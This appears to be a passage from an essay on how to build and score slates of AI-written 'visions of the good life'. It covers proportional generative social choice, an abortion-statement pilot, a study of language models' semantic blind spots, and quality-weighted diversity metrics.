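*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats each statement in a slate like a seat in a parliament. If 100 people share five statements, each statement represents 20 people. A group of 20 or more has a justified complaint if every member would rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while every member rates their assigned statement below that level. The slate is proportional if no group has such a complaint. The other statement can be any that someone could write, not just one that a participant proposed.

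The procedure for building such a slate is simple in outline:

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and set aside the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat with the people who remain until the slate has five statements.

Nobody can ask 100 people to rate every possible statement, so a language model writes candidates and predicts each person's ratings from what that person has written. Fish and colleagues prove that the slate is proportional if the model does both perfectly, but no real model does.

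They also require each person to have one statement that captures their whole view. If people could instead add up partial agreement with several statements, the slates would fill with vague, inoffensive ones. Slate A has that problem, since almost anyone could agree with part of each vision.

### The abortion pilot

The latest version of the paper describes a pilot from August 2024. One hundred US residents wrote about their views on abortion, and GPT-4o used their answers to produce five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship.

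Fish and colleagues then asked a new sample of 100 people how well each statement captured their view, and assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one person rated their assigned statement below "well".

Much of this success didn't depend on the procedure. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two levels. The statements were also about the law on a familiar controversy, and people may find it harder to recognise their whole conception of the good in one paragraph.

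The simpler slate, unlike the proportional one, included a call to criminalise abortion in all cases. Five people rated that statement "exceptionally" and their assigned statement lower. A group needs 20 members to have a justified complaint, so the proportional slate could leave their view out. A researcher measuring coverage with equal weights would count the omission as a gap.

### A word budget

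Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length. Everyone controls an equal share of the words, and a group can pool its shares to buy a statement:

Supporters needed = words in the statement × number of people ÷ words in the slate

With 80 people and 160 words, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. Small groups get short statements instead of nothing. If 100 people shared 100 words, the five who wanted a total ban on abortion would get five words, enough for "Ban abortion in all cases." But an outlook includes reasons, and five words are rarely enough to say what is good and why.

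The PROSE system produced slates from three sets of 80 drug reviews and from 41 people's comments on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its average score for how well people's assigned statements matched their views was between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. On one set of reviews, its lead over two of those methods was not statistically significant. GPT-4o, which PROSE also uses, assigned all the scores with a different prompt, so there is no direct evidence that people would prefer PROSE's slates.

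Boehmer and colleagues defend proportional space with an example in which nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. A slate that gives each opinion one statement of the same length would be highly misleading, they argue, because it hides how common each opinion is. That's a good argument if the slate is meant to summarise public opinion, but a weaker one if readers will use it to choose a way to live, because they need to understand the tenth person's view as well as the others'. Printing each outlook's share of the population next to its vision would avoid misleading them.

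### When the two slates differ

Suppose 100 people hold four outlooks between them, and a slate has room for four visions. The distance between two visions is 1 if they express different outlooks and 0.2 if they are versions of the same outlook.

| What people hold to be good | People | Visions in the proportional slate | Visions in the most diverse slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relationships | 55 | 2 | 1 |
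| Serving God | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Enjoyment | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Living in harmony with nature | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The mean pairwise distance is 0.87 for the proportional slate and 1 for the most diverse one. The proportional slate's second vision is another version of close relationships, perhaps one about friends rather than family, and the slate includes no vision for five people.

The most diverse slate fails Fish and colleagues' test because each vision can represent at most 25 people. The other 30 who value relationships are assigned to visions they don't share, and a group of 30 is large enough to have a justified complaint. But that limit makes little sense for a slate that people choose from, since any number of readers can pick the same vision. Boehmer and colleagues describe a weaker condition without the limit, under which a group can complain only if no statement on the slate satisfies anyone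 in the group. Both slates in the table meet this condition.

This suggests a compromise for slates meant for individual choice. The researcher first gives every group large enough to deserve a vision one that it accepts, then fills the remaining places with the most different outlooks. In the example, relationships and God come first, and enjoyment and nature take the other two places. Selecting for diversity alone could leave out a large group. With six outlooks and four places, a score based on distances might drop relationships altogether, because the most popular outlook could also be the one most similar to the others.

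### Are the missing ideas any good?

Models may leave out some conceptions because those conceptions are bad, in which case a less diverse slate is no worse. In October 2026, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* tested this explanation on college admissions essays, unusual uses for objects, and advice about a dishonest roommate.

A blind spot is a region of the space of possible answers where models' responses are sparse. The researchers measured how far a person's answer was into a blind spot by embedding it together with 120 answers from GPT-5-mini and averaging two scores. The first was its distance from dense groups of similar answers, and the second was how poorly it fitted into any single group. Among uses for a brick, crushing it to make dye is far from the usual ideas about building and weighing things down, while playing "extreme Jenga" falls between them.

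People's answers that were further into the blind spots did better on five of nine outcomes and no worse on the other four. The table shows how many standard deviations higher each outcome was, on average, for answers one standard deviation further into the blind spots.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Creativity of essays | 0.33 |
| Originality of advice, rated by people | 0.20 |
| Originality of advice, rated by a model | 0.17 |
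| Essay writers' SAT scores | 0.10 |
| Essay writers' college grades | 0.05 |
| Effectiveness of advice, rated by a model | 0.04 |
| Originality of uses, rated by people | 0.03 |
| Quality of advice, rated by people | 0.02 |
| Originality of uses, rated by a model | 0.01 |

The last four changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the other gains are in creativity or originality, and raters might call an answer original just because it's unusual. Quality and effectiveness are better tests of whether the missing ideas are good, and the unusual advice was about as good as the rest on both. The essays also came from students a college had admitted, so the sample probably left out many weak essays.

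Using many models didn't remove the gaps in coverage. The researchers collected ten uses for a brick from each of 66 models and compared them with the answers of 240 people. People's answers still covered a wider range, and the human answers furthest from the models' were rated more original. This comparison didn't measure whether the ideas were useful.

The study gives a reason not to assume that a conception of the good is worthless just because models rarely produce it. It can't show that a missing conception is a good one, since there is no equivalent of a grade for a view about what makes life worth living. Models probably rarely produce the cruel conception too, because developers train them to avoid such views. A missing conception should have to pass the same test for admission as any other.

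The results also suggest looking for missing outlooks in what people write rather than asking a model for stranger answers. An automatic judge rated people's answers as much more creative when they contained new ideas. For models' answers, the link between new ideas and rated creativity was close to zero for essays, weak for advice and slightly negative for uses of objects. People who thought of uses for a fork with GPT-4's help also came up with a narrower range of ideas than people who worked alone.

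### Weighting diversity by quality

A natural way to keep bad visions out is to combine diversity and quality in one score. A simple version is:

Quality-weighted diversity = average quality rating × Vendi Score

If the diversity score also takes quality into account, nonsense scores poorly however varied it is. But someone has to rate the quality, and the ratings can bring back the uniformity that the score was meant to detect.

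Rewriting each vision as a single sentence gave slate A a Vendi Score of 1.26 and slate B 1.80, which correctly ranks B as more diverse. Suppose an LLM judge that favours autonomy, friendship and nature rates each vision's quality from 0 to 1. It gives every vision in slate A 0.9. In slate B it gives pleasure 0.7, getting what one wants 0.6, obedience to God 0.3 and developing one's abilities 0.8, for an average of 0.6.

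Slate A: 0.9 × 1.26 = 1.13

Slate B: 0.6 × 1.80 = 1.08

Slate A scores higher again. A developer who wanted to improve slate B's score would start by replacing the religious vision. If slate A's fishing village replaced it and the similarities stayed the same, slate B's average quality would rise to 0.75 and its score to 1.35. Repeating this over many slates would remove religious outlooks without anyone deciding to exclude them. A minimum rating of 0.5 would remove them in one step.

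The blind-spots study also offers evidence that an automatic judge can rate a model's answers as highly creative even when they stay close to the usual ideas. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a vision adds anything to a slate.

It's safer to use quality as a pass mark, based on criteria that don't require agreeing with the outlook. Raters can check whether a vision is clear, gives a reason and gets its facts right. People who hold the outlook, or a closely related one, can judge whether the vision states it well. The researcher can then score diversity among the visions that pass. The researcher should also report the pass rate for each tradition, because 90% for secular visions and 40% for religious ones would suggest that the raters are judging the outlooks themselves.

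### Diverse for what purpose?

For a set designer who needs four different backdrops, slate A is more diverse than slate B. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, January 2026) argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context, and that the people with a stake in a system should say which differences matter and how to score them.

In an experiment from the paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, which were scored on the characters' gender and relationships. By default, the nurse was a woman with a male partner. When the opening words made the nurse a man, same-sex couples became more common. A count of distinct plots could easily have failed to show this pattern.

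*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) adds that one answer may need variety in some respects and uniformity in others. A good reply to someone with severe chronic pain offers a range of treatments but keeps the medical facts and safe doses the same. Similarly, the visions in a slate should disagree about whether pleasure makes life good, but not about whether a particular drug is addictive.

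Critics would probably reply that this makes diversity too easy to claim. A developer whose model wrote slate A could decide afterwards that variety of setting had been the purpose all along. Studies with different purposes would also be hard to compare. A reasonable answer to both problems is to state the purpose and the similarity rule before generating any slates, and to score the same slates for several purposes.

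A harder objection to answer is that people can only name differences they already know about. A panel that had never encountered Ubuntu might not think to ask whether a good life belongs to one person or is shared with others. Its slates could then vary in every way the panel asked for and still contain only visions in which the good belongs to individuals. Rios-Sialer's approach therefore depends heavily on who is on the panel. One partial remedy is to show finished slates to people from traditions that the panel lacked, ask them what assumptions all the visions share, and add their answers to the list of differences for the next study.
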